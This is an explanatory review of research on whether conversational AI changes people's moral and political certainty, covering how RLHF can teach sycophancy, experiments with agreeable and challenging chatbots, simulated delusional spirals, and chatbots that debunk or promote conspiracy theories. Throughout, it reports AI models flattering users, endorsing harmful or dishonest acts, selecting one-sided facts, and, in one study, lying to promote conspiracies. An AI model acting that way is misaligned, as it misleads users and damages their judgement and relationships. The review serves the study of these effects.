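# Does conversational AI make people more or less certain of their moral and political views?

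## What is moral certainty, and how can a change in it be measured?

Moral certainty is how sure a person is that a moral view they hold is right. Two people may both think eating meat is wrong, but one has no doubts while the other is ready to drop the view after a single good argument. Psychologists have studied such differences for decades, mostly by looking at how people respond to speeches, advertisements and one another. Chatbots are a newer influence, and people use them to talk over politics, quarrels and their own conduct. Researchers now ask whether these conversations make people more or less certain of their moral and political views.

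ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. Over 100 million users pay for it. The Chinese news site DoNews reported the December figures, citing Bloomberg, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The figures cover every kind of use, so they don't show how many people ask ChatGPT about right and wrong. But if only one user in a hundred did so in a given week, that would be 12 million people.

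### How training on approval can teach agreement

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on human judgements, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores any reply. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

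If raters favour replies that side with the user, those replies will score higher and training will make the chatbot more likely to give them. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the facts or the user's conduct deserve. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's score and β the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose that a user states a mistaken belief, and that before this training the model would agree in 30% of its replies and correct the user in the rest. If every agreeing reply scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1, agreeing replies gain a weight of about 2.7 and their share rises from 30%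 to 54%. If the scores are swapped, their share falls to 14%. Training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the raters rewarded. It also has little effect where the model almost never agreed with the mistake beforehand.

Shapira and his co-authors tested whether public reward models score agreeing replies above correcting ones. They used factual questions on which a user had hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model produce many candidate replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the rest. These questions had known answers, though, which moral disagreements seldom have.

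Human raters may also like flattery less than this account requires. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three public datasets of human choices between replies, using a language model to grade how far each reply validated the user. In the two older datasets, raters chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries, the margin was 1.5 points. Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or about their dealings with other people, the margin towards validation was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The preference for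 validation seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they receive.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other sources of agreement. Some developers replace human raters with an automated judge, and grading rules that stressed values such as empathy or social harmony made a small model slightly more sycophantic. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. Approval training is therefore a plausible cause of flattery, but not the only one, and better data could weaken its effect.

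### Position, extremity, certainty and openness

What a chatbot writes is distinct from its effect on the reader. The reader may change in four different ways, which studies often conflate.

*Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) defines an attitude as a person's overall evaluation of something, such as a politician, a policy or an act. Surveys usually measure it with one question, such as how far someone agrees, from 0 to 100, that eating meat is wrong. The answer is the person's *position*, and its distance from the midpoint is the attitude's *extremity*. Position can change without extremity changing. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 has changed sides but is no more extreme, while someone who moves from 80 to 90 stays on the same side and becomes more extreme.

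Tormala and Rucker report almost no correlation between how extreme people's views are and how much they know. People's views become more extreme when they repeat them, have time to think about them, or discuss them with others who agree. Extreme views are usually harder to change, but not always. In classic experiments, people endorsed brushing their teeth about as strongly as possible, but their support weakened easily when it was challenged, because they had never had to defend the idea.

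Measuring certainty takes a further question. In *Unpacking attitude certainty*, Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) divide certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's own attitude is, and correctness, the sense that this attitude is the right one to have. A person can be clear that they oppose euthanasia and still wonder whether they are right to. Moral certainty is certainty about correctness. To measure correctness, the researchers ask, for instance, how certain you are that your attitude towards a tax on junk food is the correct one, on a scale from 1 (not at all certain) to 9 (extremely certain).

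One set of experiments that Tormala and Rucker describe shows why certainty needs to be measured separately from position. Participants read a message arguing against a view they held and had to write down objections to it. Everyone read the same arguments, but some believed they were strong and others believed they were weak. Neither group changed its position, yet those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original view than people who had read no message. They seem to have reasoned that a view which survives a serious attack must be sound. If the experimenters had recorded only positions, they would have missed this difference in certainty, and a study of a chatbot that argues with its users could miss one in the same way.

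Agreement from other people also raises certainty. Students who learned that most of their peers shared their opinion of a new university policy became more certain of that opinion, and especially of its correctness, than students who learned that few did. They had learned nothing new about the policy. Experiments with chatbots are needed to show whether a chatbot's agreement has the same effect.

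High certainty generally makes an attitude last longer, resist argument better and guide behaviour more. But *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) tested a different idea, that certainty amplifies whatever an attitude already tends to do. If that is right, someone who is certain that they have mixed feelings about an issue might be easier to persuade than someone who is less certain that they do.

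The psychologists Julia Minson and Frances Chen define *openness to opposing reasons*, or receptiveness, as a willingness to seek out contrary opinions, consider them and judge them fairly impartially (quoted in the Shorenstein Center's *New study on receptiveness to opposing views*). An 18-item questionnaire measures this willingness, and *Why Won't You Listen to Me?* compares people's scores with their behaviour. People who scored high chose a larger share of their political material from senators of the opposing party, and their minds wandered less during a speech they disagreed with. They also rated arguments for and against a policy more even-handedly. A person can be receptive in this sense and still be quite sure of a view.

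These measures are correlated to some extent, since people tend to hold extreme views confidently, but Tormala and Rucker describe the correlations between measures of an attitude's strength as modest. An experiment can change one measure without changing another, so researchers can't safely infer a change in certainty from a change in position, or vice versa.

### Moral conviction

Moral conviction is the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or convention. It differs from certainty, since a person can be completely certain that drivers in Britain keep to the left and attach no moral weight to it. The psychologist Linda Skitka has studied moral conviction since the early 2000s by asking people how strongly they see an issue as a moral one. Other researchers had often decided for themselves which issues were moral, counting abortion, for example,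 but not the Iraq war. A typical question in Skitka's surveys is how much your feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Some people who favour legal abortion score low because they see it as a practical safeguard.

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews what correlates with high scores for moral conviction. People with stronger moral conviction on an issue tend to believe more strongly that their position is objectively true. Across 21 issues, the correlation was 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In an analysis of 39,085 cases, people with stronger moral conviction also tended to vote more and do more activism, equally on the left and the right.

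People with strong moral convictions about an issue also prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree, and in laboratory studies they sat further away from them. They made fewer compromises in bargaining games about political issues. They are also less willing to defer to authority. After the US Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, the best predictor of whether people accepted the ruling was the strength of their moral conviction on the issue, not how legitimate they had thought the Court was beforehand. In another experiment, participants read about a legal decision and then filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. Those who had read a decision that went against their moral convictions were more likely to steal the pen.

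Most of this evidence is correlational, and people who moralise an issue may differ from others in ways that surveys have not measured. But there is some experimental support. Tormala and Rucker describe research in which people received false feedback that their attitudes rested on morality and not on tradition, and those attitudes became better predictors of their intentions. Arguments can still change attitudes that are held with moral conviction. In a study of recycling, people whose attitude had a moral basis were swayed more by a moral argument against it than by a practical one.

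Skitka and colleagues insist that moral conviction is distinct from certainty and from importance, and that researchers should not use one as a stand-in for another. Measures of attitude strength sometimes relate to an outcome in the opposite direction from moral conviction. If people become more certain after talking to a chatbot, researchers can't predict from this alone that they will engage in more activism or be less tolerant, because those findings are about moral conviction, which needs its own question.

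### Reading the size of a change

Studies ask their questions on different scales, so researchers often convert the results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD). It measures how spread out a set of answers is. To find it, take each answer's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. Cohen's *d* then gives the size of an effect in SDs:

*d* = (average in the chatbot group − average in the comparison group) ÷ SD

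If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 20, and the chatbot group ends up 4 points higher than the comparison group, *d* is 0.2, which by convention is a small effect. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average member of the chatbot group would then score higher than 58% of the comparison group. With a *d* of 0.5, that figure would be 69%. The same 4 points on a question with an SD of 10 would give a *d* of 0.4, so *d* can be larger simply because people's answers varied less to begin with.

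The comparison group matters as much as the formula. Repeating an opinion can make it more extreme, so people who answer the same question before and after a conversation may shift a little just because they answered it twice.

Even a carefully calculated *d* describes only one outcome. For example, five people might rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that eating meat is wrong, and then how sure they are that their view is correct. Each then talks to a chatbot and answers both questions again. The table shows two possible sets of results, with certainty rising by the same amount in both.

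| | Position before | Position after, if nobody moves | Position after, if views converge | Certainty before | Certainty after, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | 35 | 60 | 80 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | 45 | 45 | 65 |
| Carla | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Dev | 60 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 65 |
| Ewa | 80 | 80 | 65 | 70 | 90 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

If all five people keep their positions but each becomes 20 points more certain, a study that recorded only positions would show no effect.

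If views converge, the average position is still 50, but the SD of the positions falls from 20 to 10, and the average distance from the midpoint falls from 16 points to 8. A researcher who had measured extremity would say that the chatbot softened these people, while one who had measured certainty would say that it entrenched them. A third, who had measured the variety of views across the population, would report homogenisation, meaning a fall in that variety. All three would be correct, so anyone who uses "entrench" or "soften" needs to specify whether they mean a change in certainty, extremity, or openness to reasons on the other side.

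### When being surer is no bad thing

A rise in certainty isn't always harmful. People are right to be sure that slavery was wrong, and a chatbot would not help them by lowering that certainty to 60 out of 100. Nor would it help someone by leading them to doubt an accurate judgement that their employer had cheated them. Moral conviction can also motivate people to act. Skitka and colleagues note that during a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger moral convictions about the crisis volunteered more in camps and shelters. *Moral Combat*, an episode of the radio programme Hidden Brain, is mostly about the dangers of moral certainty, but it also credits past moral convictions with America's national parks and drunk-driving laws.

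Doubt can be useful, because people whom experimenters have made unsure of an attitude usually read new information about it more carefully. But people who feel torn also tend to put off decisions, and doubt, like confidence, can arise for poor reasons. For example, the students who learned that few others shared their opinion had been given no argument against it.

Certainty about factual beliefs can be checked, because about 80% of the statements that a person is 80% sure of should turn out true. Moral certainty has no such check, at least none that everyone would accept, but researchers can examine why it changed. A person who has answered a strong objection has some reason to feel surer. Tormala and Rucker describe people who grew more certain for no good reason, simply because an experimenter told them that they had listed more thoughts on the issue than most people.

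## Does a chatbot's agreement make people surer that they are right?

Agreement from fellow students raised certainty, and agreement from a chatbot might do the same, especially since a chatbot can agree at any hour and as often as its user likes. Most experiments on this have compared people who talked to a chatbot instructed to agree with people who talked to one instructed to object. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up surer. There is less evidence that talking to an ordinary chatbot leaves people surer than not talking to one. In the broadest experiment of that kind, people became more confident while their choices moved closer together.

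### How often chatbots side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They gave the models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, a total of 11,587 messages in which someone described something they had done or might do. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed the action.

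The messages came in three sets. The first was general requests for advice. People endorsed the action in 39% of these, and the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points and would put the models at about 87%. The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the vote had gone against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of those.

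One of the Reddit users had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. In the exchange that The Decoder quotes, the most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the test. In SycEval, where three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions were challenged, 58% of the interactions counted as sycophantic, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. But that figure includes cases in which the chatbot gave up a wrong answer because the user was right. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that the chatbots abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. They also cite a test in which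 users simply stated a mistaken belief, and models from seven families agreed 64% of the time on average.

Most of these models are now old, but newer ones don't seem to differ much. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including some current in September 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1. In each message, the user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The share of supporting arguments has shown no significant trend since 2024.

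### Political views after an agreeable conversation

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured extremity and certainty separately in three experiments with 3,285 people, including roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to affirm the participant's view and another to question it, and gave a third no instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

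Iyer reports that the agreeable chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, so someone who had been 70% certain would end up at about 74%. The chatbot that questioned people lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and the researchers report that disagreeable chatbots also lowered certainty. Repetition alone can't explain these differences, because the control group also answered every question twice. The differences are small, but they followed a single brief conversation about issues most Americans have heard argued many times.

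A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test which part of sycophancy was responsible for the effects. The chatbots agreed or disagreed with people, either with or without offering facts. When the chatbots offered facts, people ended up with more extreme views if the chatbot had agreed with them than if it had disagreed. Without facts, there was no difference. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts caused the effects on both extremity and certainty, while validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

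If this is right, removing the compliments would not help much. A chatbot that never flatters its users could still entrench their views by listing only the facts that support them. Users might also find this bias hard to notice, because participants in these experiments rated the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

### Quarrels and personal dilemmas

People also ask chatbots whether they have behaved well, often when another person's feelings are at stake. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on this with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post describing behaviour that human voters had condemned and GPT-4o had excused. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

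Participants who received the endorsing replies felt more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined cases and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement. Neither a warm, human tone nor being told that the reply came from a person changed how right people felt. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

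The seven-point scale measures how people judge their own conduct, so the experiments don't directly show a rise in moral certainty. They also had no neutral group, so the gap of about one point in the real conflicts could have arisen because endorsement made people feel more in the right, criticism made them feel less so, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

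Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tried to solve this problem. For their neutral chatbot, they had GPT-4o write a reply without any instruction to take a side, then used a second call to the model to remove any remaining approval. In a study of interpersonal conflicts with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blame is a different outcome from feeling in the right, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that some of the gap they found came from the criticism.

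Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the effect of agreement builds up over time. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had no chatbot or held 12 conversations with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The conversations were about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical approval could do harm. After each conversation, participants rated how certain they were of their perspective. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks.

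The sycophantic chatbot also did not reduce intellectual humility compared with the neutral one (*d* = 0.01). It did not lead people to rate themselves further above the average person either, although Rathje and colleagues had found such an effect after one conversation. These results are the best evidence against the idea that each agreeable conversation adds a little more certainty. They do not show what happens over a year, or with a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, since the researchers reset the chat history each time.

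People with the sycophantic chatbot also became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (*d* = 0.26). That could make people less open to opposing reasons without making them any surer, because they might not raise the matter with a friend who would have objected. In the three-week study, though, people with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did.

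### How an echo can pass for evidence

A chatbot's agreement can make people surer that they are right if they mistake a repetition of their own view for independent evidence. This can happen to people who are neither vain nor careless.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Treat a moral view as an estimate of how wrong some act is, with an SD that measures the person's uncertainty. The *precision* of the estimate is 1 divided by the square of that SD, and precisions add up when someone combines independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that a person starts with an SD of 1, and so a precision of 1. A chatbot then restates the person's own view ten times in different words, and the person counts each restatement as independent evidence with a precision of 0.1:

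new precision = 1 + (10 × 0.1) = 2

new SD = 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71

The person's estimate doesn't change, because all ten restatements agree with it. But their uncertainty falls by 29%, which makes them as sure as if they had doubled their evidence, even though they have learned nothing. If they had recognised that the replies only repeated their own view, they would have given each one a precision of zero and kept an SD of 1.

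Batista and Griffiths make a similar argument about a person choosing between hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* is proportional to *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*), where *p*(*h*) is its probability beforehand and *p*(*d* | *h*) is the chance of seeing that data if *h* is true. An impartial source takes its data from the world. In their model, a sycophantic chatbot instead produces the data one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true, but the user updates as though the data came from the world.

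A user might be trying to guess a hidden rule for sequences of three numbers, and think that "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. If the first rule allows 10 sequences and the second allows 100, the example 8-10-12 has a probability of 1 in 10 under the first rule and 1 in 100 under the second. After seeing it, the user should be 91% sure of the first rule, and after a second such example, 99%. This reasoning is sound if the examples are a random sample from the true rule, because a random even sequence would seldom rise by two, but the examples are no evidence for the first rule if the chatbot picked them to fit what the user had just said.

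With an impartial source, by contrast, users' beliefs approach the truth as they see more examples. Batista and Griffiths also prove that a round with the sycophantic chatbot does not change the average probability that users assign to each hypothesis, even though each user becomes surer of the hypothesis they started with.

They tested the idea with a version of this game, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. The table shows the results for four versions of the chatbot.

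| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version, with instructions to make participants feel intelligent and correct, led 11.8% of them to the rule.

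The chatbot with no instruction about choosing sequences performed much like the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. But most of the difference in confidence between the groups arose because people rightly became less sure of wrong guesses when they saw sequences that didn't fit them. The confirming chatbot raised confidence fairly little, and did harm mainly by not showing people those sequences. Some of the comparisons are also weaker than they look. The difference between the confirming and contradicting versions in how often people found the right answer was not statistically significant, and 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final rating, against 2% of those who saw confirming ones.

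In the game, the chatbot is also the only source of evidence. People who discuss abortion or a family quarrel with a chatbot have other sources, and their moral views are not guesses about a rule that someone can reveal at the end.

### Spirals in a perfectly rational user

Some people have developed delusional beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One accountant came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) asks whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

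In the simulation, a user is unsure whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. At each turn she says that it is true or that it is false, with a probability that matches her current belief. The chatbot then has two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever would best support the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent evidence. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 turns at each level.

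A simulated user who believes that every reply is impartial multiplies her odds that one side is right by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4) each time a reply favours that side. If she starts at even odds, she passes 99% confidence once that side has had 12 more favourable replies than the other. She is then more likely to voice that opinion again, which brings more support for it. Very few simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. The rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

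Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate but did not remove the problem. Each piece of evidence points the wrong way 40% of the time, so when the chatbot can choose between two, at least one does in 64% of turns (1 − 0.6²). A fully sycophantic chatbot will therefore give a user who voices the false opinion true evidence for it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts fits this account.

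Warning users about flattery also helped in simulations by Chandra and colleagues. The simulated users knew that the chatbot might flatter them and estimated how often it did so from its replies. They were much less likely to spiral, but when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still at higher risk than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became easier to detect. Chatbots that flattered by selecting true facts misled these wary users more often than chatbots that made things up, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

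A simulation like this shows that even a rational user can fall into a spiral. It can't show how common spirals are, because the rates depend on numbers the researchers chose and the simulated user has nobody else to talk to.

### Chatbots that nobody told to flatter

Most of the increases in certainty came from chatbots instructed to agree. Rathje and colleagues predicted that GPT-4o would make people's views on gun control more extreme even without such instructions, but it did not do so significantly. Default chatbots may handle party politics more cautiously than personal quarrels. Cheng and colleagues also gave their chatbots instructions in the live conversations about real conflicts, but they checked that the agreeable one endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Their agreeable condition is therefore fairly realistic, but the critical condition is less so, since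 few people have a chatbot that tells them they were wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a nearly ordinary chatbot with using none. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists and psychologists often study. In one, participants chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger, when the amount sent would double but had a 10% chance of getting lost. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending little or sending a lot. Then they either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with a system prompt meant to imitate ChatGPT's style.

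This chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. The gap averaged 1.03 SD without a chatbot and was 0.22 SD smaller after a conversation. The effect was no weaker in decisions with a moral side, such as sharing money or contributing to a common pot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen.

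The convergence almost disappeared when the chatbot was made more sycophantic. Its system prompt told it to help participants feel confident in their leaning, and the share of supporting arguments rose to 77%. Even then, participants did not end up further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did, which again suggests that content matters more than tone.

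Participants who had talked to the ordinary chatbot also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. They seem to have become surer of the choice they ended up with, which was often more moderate than the one they had been leaning towards, so this is not quite entrenchment. Conlon and Schwardmann separately asked how sure people were that the right answer was above or below a threshold such as $1.50, and on that question the conversations did not push people with opposite leanings further apart.

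Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a flattering chatbot can still moderate people's choices because users expect some flattery and discount it, while learning from the rest of what the chatbot tells them. In support, they found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. But other evidence suggests that people discount flattery poorly. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments judged agreeable chatbots to be unbiased, and those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described them as "objective" or "fair". Sun and Wang found that people can often recognise excessive praise, but may see a chatbot as more authentic when it shifts towards their opinion in a neutral tone, according to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*. Users may therefore discount compliments but fail to notice when a chatbot selects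 arguments that favour their view.

Few people have much of their identity invested in how to divide $3, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could have stronger effects on decisions where people do. An average can also hide large effects on a few people. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, most wary users learned to discount a flattering chatbot, but a few still became nearly certain of something false.

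Some of the added confidence was justified, because participants' errors on decisions with a correct answer were 0.12 SD smaller after they talked to the chatbot. They also grew more confident in decisions that had no correct answer and depended on their own preferences or values, such as how much to give away.

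## Can a chatbot that argues back make people less sure or less hostile?

A chatbot that argues against a false belief can make people much less sure of it, and in one well-known study the effect lasted at least two months. Results for politics are more mixed. Chatbots can shift people's positions by a few points, and some conversations make people feel warmer towards the opposing party, but most of that warmth disappears within weeks. Few of these experiments separately asked people how sure they were of a political view. In one that did, Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that questioned people's views made them slightly less certain and slightly less extreme.

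### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that facts would do little to change belief in conspiracy theories, because people hold these beliefs to meet a need, such as a sense of control or security. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because a general rebuttal does not address the particular evidence that convinced a believer. Believers often know a lot about their theory, much of it wrong, and a chatbot can respond to whatever evidence they bring up.

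Participants described in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and what they thought supported it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a single statement, which the participants rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out anyone whose rating was below 50. They then gave the chatbot each person's reasons and rating, and told it to talk the person out of the belief. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the chatbot about an unrelated subject. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

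In the first experiment, belief fell by about 21% among people who discussed their theory, compared with 1% in the control group. At that rate, someone who began at 80 would end at about 63, still inclined to believe the theory but much less sure of it. About 27% of those who discussed their theory dropped below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the discussion group than in the control group in this experiment, and by 12.3 points more in a second, larger one.

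Costello and his co-authors recontacted participants in the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return towards the old belief. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had fully returned to their old belief, the difference would still have been 12.7 points. The conversations also worked on politically charged theories, such as claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. People who called their theory extremely important to their personal beliefs moved less, by 5.8 points, and people who trusted AI or public institutions moved more.

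The 16.8-point fall in the first experiment is a better guide to how much people changed than its Cohen's *d* of 1.15, which is very large for an eight-minute conversation. Cohen's *d* divides the change by the standard deviation, which was only about 15 points here, probably partly because everyone began in the upper half of the scale.

The data also contained errors. *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the published analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the dataset. In September 2026, Costello and his co-authors corrected the paper's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and still show a drop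 in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The more detailed figures, such as the 16.8 points, date from before the correction.

Other experiments make it unlikely that the result was an accident of one dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it twice at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran a further experiment with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another kind of unfounded belief. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert.

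Confidence in the belief fell whether the conversation partner was labeled an AI or an expert, so people do not seem to change their minds merely because they regard a computer as neutral. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* explains that the label could have mattered in either direction, since people might find an AI less judgmental than an expert or find the same argument more credible from a person.

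Most of these theories were old enough for good rebuttals to exist, but newer theories are harder to rebut because fewer facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Those who suspected a conspiracy had a five-turn conversation with a model meant to reduce their suspicion. Uko (2026, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*) reports that researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon have shown that chatbots can counter new conspiracy theories while they are still emerging.

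### What happens when the chatbot is wrong

Chatbots seem to reduce belief in conspiracy theories mainly by presenting facts. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the conspiracy conversation. The chatbot still reduced belief when people were told it was trying to change their minds, when they were asked to debate it, when it gave short replies, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade them. The effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting any counter-evidence.

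Rathje and colleagues likewise attributed the effects of agreeable chatbots to one-sided facts. Facts can therefore raise or lower certainty, depending on which ones a chatbot presents. A chatbot can also present false claims.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The researchers allowed the chatbots to lie. Across several leading models, the chatbots could both raise and lower belief substantially, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants whose chatbot promoted the theory rated it more informative and collaborative than the others rated theirs, and they reported greater trust in AI.

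Arguments against the conspiracy theories had an advantage in some respects. They produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of arguments in favour. When participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments against the theories greatly improved what they wrote, while arguments in favour made little difference. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards depend on whoever builds or instructs the chatbot.

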